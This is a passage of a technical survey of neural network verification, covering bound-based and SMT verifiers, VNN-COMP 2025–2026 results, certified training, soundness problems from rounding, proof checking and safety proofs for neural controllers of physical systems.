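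A doubly non-negative relaxation closes this gap. It builds the matrix from quantities that can never be negative in a real run, such as $f$ and $f - b$, and requires every product of two of them to be non-negative as well. In the mixture, the product $(f_1 - x)f_2$ averages −0.5, so the relaxation rejects it. In fact it proves the exact answer. Since $f_1^2 = f_1 x$ and $f_2^2 = f_2 x$,

$$(f_1 - f_2)^2 = -f_1(f_2 - x) - f_2(f_1 - x).$$

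Both products on the right are non-negative, so the square can't be positive, and $f_1$ must equal $f_2$.

Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, tested this relaxation on small networks with random weights. It matched the exact answer in all but two instances, while the ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew. But a standard solver ran out of memory on a toy network with 11 hidden layers of 11 nodes. Zhang and colleagues therefore represent the large matrix with a much smaller one that has two columns, so solving the problem takes far less computation.

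The smaller problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum above the global one. A verifier that used this value could wrongly report that the specification holds. Zhang and colleagues therefore search separately for a certificate that the minimum is global. Their method never certified a wrong minimum, but the search currently requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the one they wanted to avoid. It is also unknown whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks.

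Wang and colleagues compared several of these approaches on a digit network, with 200 images and $\delta = 0.3$:

| Method | Images proved robust | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN without splits | 1.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 43.4% | over 20 hours |
| Multi-neuron relaxation (PRIMA) | 44.5% | 136 seconds |
| Cheap bounds with splits (β-CROWN) | 70.5% | 21 seconds |

At most 76.5% of the images could be robust, because the network mislabelled the others or an attack succeeded on them. Bounds that take little compute, combined with splits, also proved more images robust than the semidefinite method on all six networks for colour photographs, though by a smaller margin.

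Semidefinite methods have a more specialised use when input changes are limited in Euclidean distance. These changes form a ball, but methods like α-CROWN enclose the possible values in a box. The corners of a box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is 28 times for a digit image with 784 pixels. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, use semidefinite constraints to find lines that fit the rounder shape, then pass those lines backward as CROWN does. On five image classifiers, this raised the share of images proved robust by 17 to 57.5 percentage points. They consider pure semidefinite methods impractical above about 10,000 nodes.

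### From Reluplex to Marabou and NeuralSAT

The SMT approach has also moved towards bounds. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, still searches for values that satisfy the linear constraints and deals with broken ReLU pairs afterwards. But it also passes linear bounds through the layers to settle ReLUs in advance, and it can reduce the total error of all the broken pairs instead of repairing them one at a time. In results that Zhou and colleagues collected from the annual competitions, Marabou proved 134 properties of the small ACAS Xu networks, nearly as many as the 138 that α,β-CROWN proved. It proved none on two benchmarks of larger image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved more than 100 each.

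The SMT approach also includes learning from conflicts, which Ehlers already used in Planet. A SAT solver chooses states for the ReLUs, and a linear program checks whether they are compatible. When they aren't, Planet looks for a small group of choices that is enough to cause the conflict and adds a clause that forbids this group from then on.

NeuralSAT combines this kind of learning with modern bounds. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, it follows the design of SMT solvers such as Z3, but its theory solver uses relaxations of the network to detect impossible cases. Suppose the subtraction example is part of a larger network, and the specification can fail only if $y$ is at least 0.1. If the solver assumes that the first node is active and the second inactive, $y$ must be 0, so it can learn the clause "the first node is inactive or the second is active". This clause holds whatever the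 states of the other ReLUs, whereas ordinary branch and bound might have to rule out the same pair again in many cases. NeuralSAT came second to α,β-CROWN in the 2025 competition, and its developers say that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks.

The leading tools have mostly dropped the feature that gave Reluplex its name, a simplex search that repairs ReLUs as it runs. They still split cases and use tighter bounds to settle more ReLUs after each split. Bound tightening was a supporting step in Reluplex, but later tools made it their main method. Reluplex took days to check a single property of the ACAS Xu networks. Zhou and colleagues' GPU-based verifier proved 139 ACAS Xu properties in a total of two and a half minutes.

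## What current verifiers can prove and how far to trust their answers

Each ACAS Xu network has only 300 ReLUs and five inputs, so an engineer can infer little about other networks from fast proofs on these. The broadest evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organizers run many tools on the same problems. Its results also show how often verifiers give wrong answers.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

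On each problem, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. Each benchmark is a set of related problems with a total computing time of at most about six hours. The tool with the most points on a benchmark gets a score of 100 for it, and the others are scored in proportion to their points. Developers choose their tools' settings before they see the final problems.

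In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and an extended track had nine more. Kaulen and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | "Holds" | "Violated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
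| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 1,122 | 317 |

The per-benchmark results add up to 2,699 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved about 95% of them. The 124 it did not solve all involve image classifiers. ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Three tools solved all 186 of its problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

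The July 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 points and 3,164 solved problems. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organizers counted none of its answers as incorrect. PyRAT came third with 2,679.

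Another newcomer, SuperSimple, first attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then computes bounds without any case splits, and gives up if neither works. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so most counterexamples in the competition are evidently easy to find, while most proofs need case splits.

### What the network sizes hide

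The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, which makes it sound as if verifiers can handle large image classifiers. But the difficulty of a problem depends more on how many inputs may vary, how far they may vary, and how the network was trained. These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2025 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
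| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Road scenes from a generator (cGAN) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Camera motion (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Vision transformers | about 70,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 43 | 2 |

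DLV once reported a street sign as safe on a VGG16 network after trying a tiny fraction of the possible changes. The 17 VGG16 results here are proofs, but the permitted changes range from all 150,528 input values down to a single pixel. VGG16's early layers use 3×3 filters, so changing one pixel affects only 9 positions in the first layer and 25 in the second, and leaves the rest of those layers unchanged. In that case, the verifier has to bound only a small part of the network's activity, at least at first. Even so, the other tools solved fewer of the 18 problems, with nnenum solving 15, PyRAT 14 and NNV only one.

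The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input region itself.

The camera-motion benchmark tests whether a classifier of indoor objects still gives an object the same label when the camera moves. Typical movements are shifts of 0.01 millimetres and rotations of 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at one metre per second covers 0.01 millimetres in ten microseconds. The specification covers somewhat more images than the movement itself produces, because it lets each pixel vary independently between its lowest and highest values during the movement. Still, a proof for such a small movement is of little use to a robot that has to cross a room.

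The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each pixel value may change by at most 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, first removed the images that were easy to verify and those for which an attack succeeded. The 125 proofs out of 200 are therefore not an estimate of the share of ordinary images a verifier could handle.

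The competition also shows verifiers at their best, since their developers prepare them for the benchmarks. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 published image classifiers, using 100 images for each. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of processor time. With $\delta = 0.012$, about three brightness levels out of 255, the results for ReLU networks without pooling layers were:

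| Images | Verifiers | Queries | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Five without a GPU | 2,500 | 1,913 | 42 |
| Digits | Three with a GPU | 2,500 | 2,308 | 948 |
| Colour photographs | Five without a GPU | 2,500 | 972 | 0 |
| Colour photographs | Three with a GPU | 2,500 | 2,364 | 1,048 |

An engineer who tries only one tool may miss answers that another would find. For the colour photographs, the GPU-based verifiers found 2,262 counterexamples and only 102 proofs. Faster verifiers wouldn't help much with those networks, because they usually violate the specification.

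### Training networks that verifiers can handle

Certified training changes the network so that more specifications are true and easier to prove. Ordinary training measures the network's error on each training image and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs in a box around the image, usually with interval arithmetic, and measures the worst error that these bounds allow. Reducing this second error pushes the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow.

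Interval bounds are loose, so a network that trains on them alone has to give up a lot of accuracy. The method MTL-IBP therefore mixes them with an attack:

$$L = (1 - \kappa)\, L_{\text{attack}} + \kappa\, L_{\text{bounds}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the error on an adversarial example that an attack finds during training, $L_{\text{bounds}}$ is the worst error the interval bounds allow, and $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Raising $\kappa$ trades accuracy for a network that is easier to verify.

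For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six networks in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. Ladner and colleagues give these figures:

| Images and $\delta$ | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
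|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Networks with ordinary training label well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. To get guarantees at 8/255, a change still faint to the eye, engineers have to accept a network that mislabels more than four in ten unaltered images. That is a large loss of accuracy for most applications, and a wrong label on an unaltered image can cause an accident just as easily as a wrong label on an adversarial image.

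Timeouts make the two networks for 2/255 hard to compare. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of its images. If all of those images are robust, the wide network's true figure is 74.61%, compared with at most 72.62% for the standard network, so nobody knows which is more robust. The timeouts for all six networks add up to about 35 days of computing.

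Certified accuracy is also measured on test images with known labels, so it does not guarantee that the network will label a new image correctly.

### Text classifiers and language models

The classifiers in the safeNLP benchmark have only about 4,000 parameters each, with 30 inputs and 128 ReLUs. Their specifications are boxes of sentence embeddings. A much larger language model, Sentence-BERT, computes the embeddings, and the proofs don't cover it. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, but it proved only 433 and found counterexamples for the other 647, even though the networks were trained to resist attacks within such boxes.

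A language model with 100 billion parameters is about 25 million times as large as these classifiers, and its structure is also harder to bound. The attention layers in a transformer apply softmax functions and multiply quantities that both depend on the input. The vision transformers in the competition also have attention layers, but their designers simplified the networks by replacing layer normalization with batch normalization. Layer normalization rescales values by an amount that depends on the input, while batch normalization is a fixed linear function after training.

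Text has a finite number of possible inputs, but this helps only for very short changes. If each of 20 words in a sentence has five acceptable alternatives, including the original, there are about 95 trillion versions of the sentence. A verifier can't run the model on each one, so it has to compute bounds on the model's output that hold for all of them. A chatbot also generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and feeds each token back into the network. A proof about a 100-token answer would have to cover 100 passes through the model, with a choice among thousands of tokens after each.

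Researchers have started to work on verifying generative models. In September 2026, NeuralSAT's developers published *ZonoGPT*, a method meant as a step towards verifying large GPT models. But the competition results are about small classifiers, and they don't support any guarantee about what a deployed chatbot will write. Even with a fast enough verifier, someone would have to specify what counts as a good answer.

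### Statistical guarantees

When a network is too large for a verifier, engineers can use random samples to get statistical guarantees. These are weaker than proofs about every input because they can miss rare failures that an attacker could find.

**Randomised smoothing** builds a new classifier from an existing network $f$. It adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if this label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the new classifier keeps the label within a Euclidean distance of

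$$r = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The reasoning is easiest to see in one dimension. Shifting the input also shifts the noise, so $f$ may return the label less often. In the worst case, $f$ returns the label exactly when the noise is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and a shift of that size lowers the probability to one half.

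The theorem is proven, but $p$ has to be estimated from samples. Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ and all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. Then $p$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives an $r$ of about 0.95. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can give at this noise level, however robust the classifier is. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, this radius allows every pixel to change by 0.034, or a single pixel to change almost from black to white.

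The method's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the size or structure of $f$. But it guarantees the smoothed classifier rather than $f$ itself, it needs many runs for every image, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Conformal prediction gives a probabilistic guarantee about a random input. Suppose an engineer draws 999 random inputs, measures how far the network's output is from the desired value on each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The error on a new input from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so there is at least a 99% chance that it will be no larger than the 990th error in the list. This does not rule out an adversarial example that occupies a millionth of the box, and an attacker will not choose inputs at random.

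In the 2025 competition, NNV returned "holds" for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 and found counterexamples for 29. NNV therefore returned "holds" for at least 19 problems that had counterexamples. These answers probably came from NNV's conformal mode for large networks, which its developers describe as giving only probabilistic guarantees. In 2026, NNV returned only 93 "holds" answers on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, and none of them counted as incorrect.

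SobolBox also relies on samples. It searches for extreme outputs and returns "holds" if none of those it finds violates the specification. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. On the sentence classifiers, it returned "holds" 816 times. The organizers judged such answers in two ways, and under the stricter one, 403 of them (about half) were wrong.

### When verifiers disagree

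Nobody knows the right answer to most competition problems in advance. When tools disagree, the organizers ask for the counterexample and run the network on it. If the output violates the specification, the tools that returned "holds" were wrong. If it doesn't, or if no tool found a counterexample, the organizers accept "holds". König similarly counted disputed problems as proved, because some verifiers don't return counterexamples. These rules are practical, but they treat "holds" as correct by default, so an error goes undetected if every tool misses the counterexample.

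In 2025 even the counterexamples became a matter of dispute. The organizers discovered that the same input can give different outputs on different hardware, because of rounding. A counterexample could violate the specification on the machine that found it and satisfy it on the machine that checked it. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that miss a violation by up to one millionth. The number of incorrect results rose from 62 to 495:

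| Tool | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, small tolerance | Main source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | Sentence classifiers |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | Camera motion |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |

Without the tolerance, contradictory answers could both earn points. This is how NNV, with 190 "holds" answers, came first on CIFAR-100. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers became errors and its score for the benchmark fell to zero, while α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on all 16 benchmarks. Some disputed specifications may hold by a tiny margin, so some of the 495 results may be mathematically correct. This makes little difference to an engineer, because nobody should rely on a margin of a millionth.

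SoundnessBench tests for errors directly. The α,β-CROWN team built networks with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a verifier with a faulty proof method will tend to return "holds". All 50 problems in 2025 had a counterexample, and the public description said so. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but returned "holds" for 12 others, and CORA found none and returned "holds" for 18. α,β-CROWN's lead is unsurprising because its team designed the benchmark, but the 30 "holds" answers from NeuralSAT and CORA are still wrong.

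Verifiers can also inherit faults from the software they use. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou gave unsound results on the vision transformers. Marabou computes some bounds and then passes the problem to Gurobi. Brix, Bak and colleagues report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) that Gurobi could return "infeasible" where counterexamples should exist. Several leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck, also use Gurobi for some problems, and SuperSimple computes its bounds with α,β-CROWN's library. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if both depend on the same component.

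ACT, one of the 2026 tools, includes a check for faulty bounds that needs little computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the value at each node lies within the bounds the verifier computed. A single value outside them proves there is a bug. But sample inputs rarely reach the extreme values, so bounds only slightly too narrow will usually pass.

The organizers changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and a fixed version of one program computes the output. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that returned "holds", so two tools can still both score with contradictory answers. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise and accept that results very close to the border may depend on numerical details.

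The 2026 count of incorrect results is harder to interpret because it includes missing counterexamples. Agate had 955, which its developer attributes at least partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA one each.

### Rounding in the verifier and in the deployed network

Rounding had already caused Reluplex to return false counterexamples. A false "holds" is more dangerous, and it can arise even from a simple sum. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216 again. This means that

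$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0, \qquad (16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1.$$

Computers round after each floating-point operation, so the order of the operations can change the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives the exact answer, 1. A GPU may add up a layer's weighted sums in a different order from an ordinary processor, so a counterexample can work on one machine and fail on another.

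Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use floating-point errors. They looked for images that the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues could only just prove robust. They found altered versions of these images, close to the edge of the permitted region, that the real network mislabelled even though the verifier had proved that none existed.

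In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks designed to make the same verifier give wrong answers. They combined very large and very small numbers so that the solver's rounding hid part of the network's behaviour, and the verifier reported robustness for networks with obvious adversarial examples. They could also add a hidden backdoor to an existing network, which matters to a company verifying a network bought from a supplier it doesn't trust. They suggested adding a little random noise to the weights as a defence, because the construction depends on exact values.

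A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding its bounds outwards, as ReluVal does. PyRAT's developers say that it is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. But these bounds are only guaranteed to contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and the deployed network rounds too. In the sum above, a verifier that subtracts first gets the interval from 1 to 1 with no rounding error. If the deployed program adds first, it outputs 0, which lies outside the interval.

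In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) made this argument about verifiers in general. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behavior accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They also argued that covering all the ways a deployed network might round is much harder than verifying the exact network.

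How much rounding errors matter depends on who made the network. In a network with ordinary weights, rounding usually changes the outputs by far less than a thousandth. If a verifier proves that the right label leads by at least 0.1 everywhere in the region, errors that small can't change the answer. Engineers can therefore get some protection by requiring a margin in the specification, though fewer proofs will then succeed. A margin offers much less protection against a hostile designer, who can choose the weights so that a tiny rounding error grows from layer to layer.

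### Proofs that another program can check

An engineer doesn't have to trust a verifier that also supplies a proof for a much simpler program to check. For a linear program, such a proof is just a list of multipliers that turn the constraints into an obvious contradiction, as in the simplex example that ended with $0 \ge 5$. Take the network that computes $|x|$, with $x$ between −1 and 1, and suppose a counterexample needs $y \ge 1.1$. If $x$ is positive, then $y = x$, and the constraints are

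$$y \ge 1.1, \qquad -x \ge -1, \qquad x - y = 0.$$

Adding them gives $0 \ge 0.1$. The other case works the same way. The full proof is a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and repeats the additions with exact fractions. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the multipliers.

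*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added proofs of this kind to Marabou and tested them on the ACAS Xu networks, where the proofs usually required little extra time. NeuralSAT's developers have since published a method for generating and checking proofs. In principle, tools like α,β-CROWN could do something similar, with a checker that uses the final slopes $\alpha$ and multipliers $\beta$ to recompute the bounds in exact arithmetic.

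Proof size is the main obstacle. Fast verifiers may go through half a million cases for one problem. If each case needs a multiplier for each of 3,000 ReLUs, the proof contains about 1.5 billion numbers. Checking can also slow down the search. In the 2026 SAT Competition, the developers of the parallel solver Mallob entered an extra version that checks its proofs while it runs. According to their university, KIT (2026), this version did significantly worse overall but gives extremely high confidence in its results. It also used a different solver internally, which may explain part of the difference in performance.

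VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs for "holds" answers, though both the 2025 and 2026 organizers describe this as a longer-term goal. Proofs would be especially useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which returned "holds" 1,947 times in 2026 and was written mostly by an AI model. People could then review only the much shorter proof checker instead of all of the tool's code.

Checking a proof would also expose the verifier bugs and solver errors described above, but not a difference between the exact network and the deployed one. To cover the deployed network, the proof would have to model its program's arithmetic, including the order in which the program adds numbers.

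## Proving safety for a network that steers a physical system

The proofs so far concern a single run of a network. A network that steers a robot or an aircraft runs repeatedly, and each output changes the input to the next run. Suppose a verifier has proved that a car's controller always brakes when an obstacle is less than 20 metres away. The car may still hit the obstacle, because the proof doesn't show that the controller brakes hard enough or that 20 metres is enough to stop at the car's current speed.

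A controller and the physical system it steers form a closed loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe it by an equation of this form:

$$x' = f(x, u), \qquad u = \pi(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system (for a car, its position and speed), $\pi$ is the network, $u$ is its output, and $f$ is a model of the physics. In this section $x'$ is the state one step later, whereas in the definition of robustness it was a second input. Substituting the network into the model gives one function, $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. The system is safe if applying $g$ repeatedly never leads from an allowed starting state to an unsafe one.

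### Following all possible states forward

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and repeats three steps:

1. Enclose all the outputs the network can give on the current set.
2. Enclose all the states to which those outputs can lead.
3. Check the new enclosure for unsafe states, then use it as the current set.

If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe up to that time. But an enclosure usually includes some states that the system can't reach, and the next round starts from those states too, so the errors build up.

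Suppose $x$ is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, negative on the left and positive on the right. A small network computes the correction

$$u = -0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

which equals $-0.5x$, and the car moves to $x' = x + u$. Its distance from the centre halves at every step. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre and must stay within 5 metres.

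| Step | True range | With intervals | With linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.75 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 | ±0.56 |
| 3 | ±0.13 | ±3.38 | ±0.42 |
| 4 | ±0.06 | ±5.06 | ±0.32 |

Interval arithmetic gives $u$ a range of −0.5 to 0.5 at the start. It then adds the ranges of $x$ and $u$ as if they were independent, which allows a car at $x = 1$ to steer further right. The enclosure therefore grows by half at every step. By the fourth step it extends past 5 metres, too wide to prove the car safe, although the real car is within about 6 centimetres of the centre.

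Linear bounds of the kind CROWN computes preserve the dependence of $u$ on $x$. If $x$ is between $-r$ and $r$, then under these bounds $u$ is within $0.25r$ of $-0.5x$. So $x'$ is within $0.25r$ of $0.5x$, and at most $0.75r$ from the centre. This enclosure is still too wide, but it is narrower than the interval that contained $x$.

With several state variables, the shape of the enclosure can also make it grow. Suppose each step turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin. The true set never changes size, but an upright box around a turned square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the square. After eight steps, one full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as at the start. Tools therefore use shapes that can turn with the motion, or Taylor models, which describe the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval. They can also split the starting set into smaller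 pieces and follow each one, but each variable they split multiplies the number of pieces.

### What reachability tools have proved

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, has a category for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 benchmarks:

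| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Controller updates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all four |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | 10 or 20 | All proved by three tools |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 50 | Proved by three |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3 | 10 s | 10 | Depends on the initial climb rate |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | Proved by three |
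| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | 20 | One proved by two tools, one violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | Violated |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | 30 | Proved by at least three |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by two |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Open |
| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | 30 | One proved by four tools, one by two |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | Open for the full starting set |

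The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and they take the state directly as input instead of camera images. Many of the starting sets are small too. In the attitude benchmark, each of the six variables starts in an interval only 0.01 wide.

The difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. The quadrotor has 12, and CORA proved its property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour, after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach proved it only when each of the six starting ranges was a hundredth as wide. The pole on a cart has only four variables, but its controller acts 50 times a second, so errors can build up over 500 control steps. CORA proved that property only after reducing every starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

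In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit that falls as they get closer. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit's non-linear form. The starting set also leaves little margin. At its worst corner, the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an enclosure only 2% too wide fails. JuliaReach did find a proof with half the range of starting velocities.

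Training can make a closed loop easier to verify, as it can for image classifiers. The navigation benchmark includes one controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

The result can also depend on how a tool models the controller's timing, so a proof for one timing may not hold for another. The pendulum's controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. Three tools proved that this system meets its specification. Immrax, which can only model a controller that reacts continuously, found a violation with the same network.

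*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and had a fifth tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 solved almost the same problems as in 2025. They improved mainly in speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on one double-pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

### Barrier functions

A reachability proof for five seconds doesn't cover the sixth. A certificate can cover all future time, because it reduces safety to conditions on a single step. For safety, the usual certificate is a barrier function $B$, which must satisfy three conditions:

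- $B(x) \le 0$ at every starting state.
- $B(x) > 0$ at every unsafe state.
- Whenever $B(x) \le 0$, also $B(g(x)) \le 0$.

The system starts on the safe side of the boundary, and no step can take it across. In the lane example, $B(x) = |x| - 2$ works. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and the unsafe states are more than 5 metres away. For the third condition, the linear bounds with $r = 2$ show that a car within 2 metres of the centre is within 1.5 metres after the next step. This calculation proves safety for any number of steps, and its error cannot accumulate because it covers only one step.

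In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (2018), Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues found a barrier function for a network that steers a simple model of a car along a path. They used linear programming to fit a candidate function to simulated runs, chose one of its level sets as the boundary, and checked the barrier conditions with an SMT solver. They used the simulations only to find the candidate, so the proof doesn't depend on whether the simulated runs were representative.

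However, SMT solvers limit the size of the networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead uses bounds like CROWN's to verify barrier functions that are themselves networks. In continuous time, the third condition concerns the rate at which $B$ changes, which is the slope of $B$ multiplied by the velocity of the state. Both factors depend on $x$, so the method also needs linear bounds on products, known as McCormick relaxations.

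### Lyapunov functions

Engineers often want a system to settle at a goal state $x^*$, such as a drone hovering in one place, as well as to avoid unsafe states. A Lyapunov function $V$ proves this if

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(g(x)) < V(x) \ \text{ for all } x \ne x^*.$$

A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. In the lane example, $V(x) = |x|$ is a Lyapunov function because it halves at every step.

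In practice, researchers check the conditions only within some region, such as a box. The system must not leave this region, because $V$ might rise outside it. So they look for a level $c$ such that all states with $V(x) \le c$ lie inside the region. Since $V$ falls, a system that starts in this set stays there and approaches the goal. The set is part of the goal's region of attraction, and a larger certified set is more useful.

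Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN checks such a condition. The user combines the controller, the physical model and $V$ into one function,

$$F(x) = V(x) - V(f(x, \pi(x))),$$

and the verifier has to prove that $F$ is positive. It uses branch and bound, splitting the box of states rather than individual ReLUs. The physical model may contain functions such as sines, as long as the verifier has linear bounds for them.

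In the lane example with $x$ between 0.5 and 1, suppose we bound the two terms of $F$ separately. $V(x)$ is at least 0.5 and $V(g(x))$ is at most 0.5, so $F$ is at least 0, which isn't quite enough. Splitting the interval at 0.75 raises the lower bound to 0.125 on the first part and 0.25 on the second, so both parts pass.

Splitting can't succeed at the goal itself, where $F$ is exactly 0. Verifiers therefore leave out a small region around the goal or allow a tolerance. A tolerance alone would be risky, since $V$ could then creep upward by a tiny amount at every step. The example program by Li and colleagues avoids this by requiring

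$$V(g(x)) < 0.9\,V(x) + 0.000001.$$

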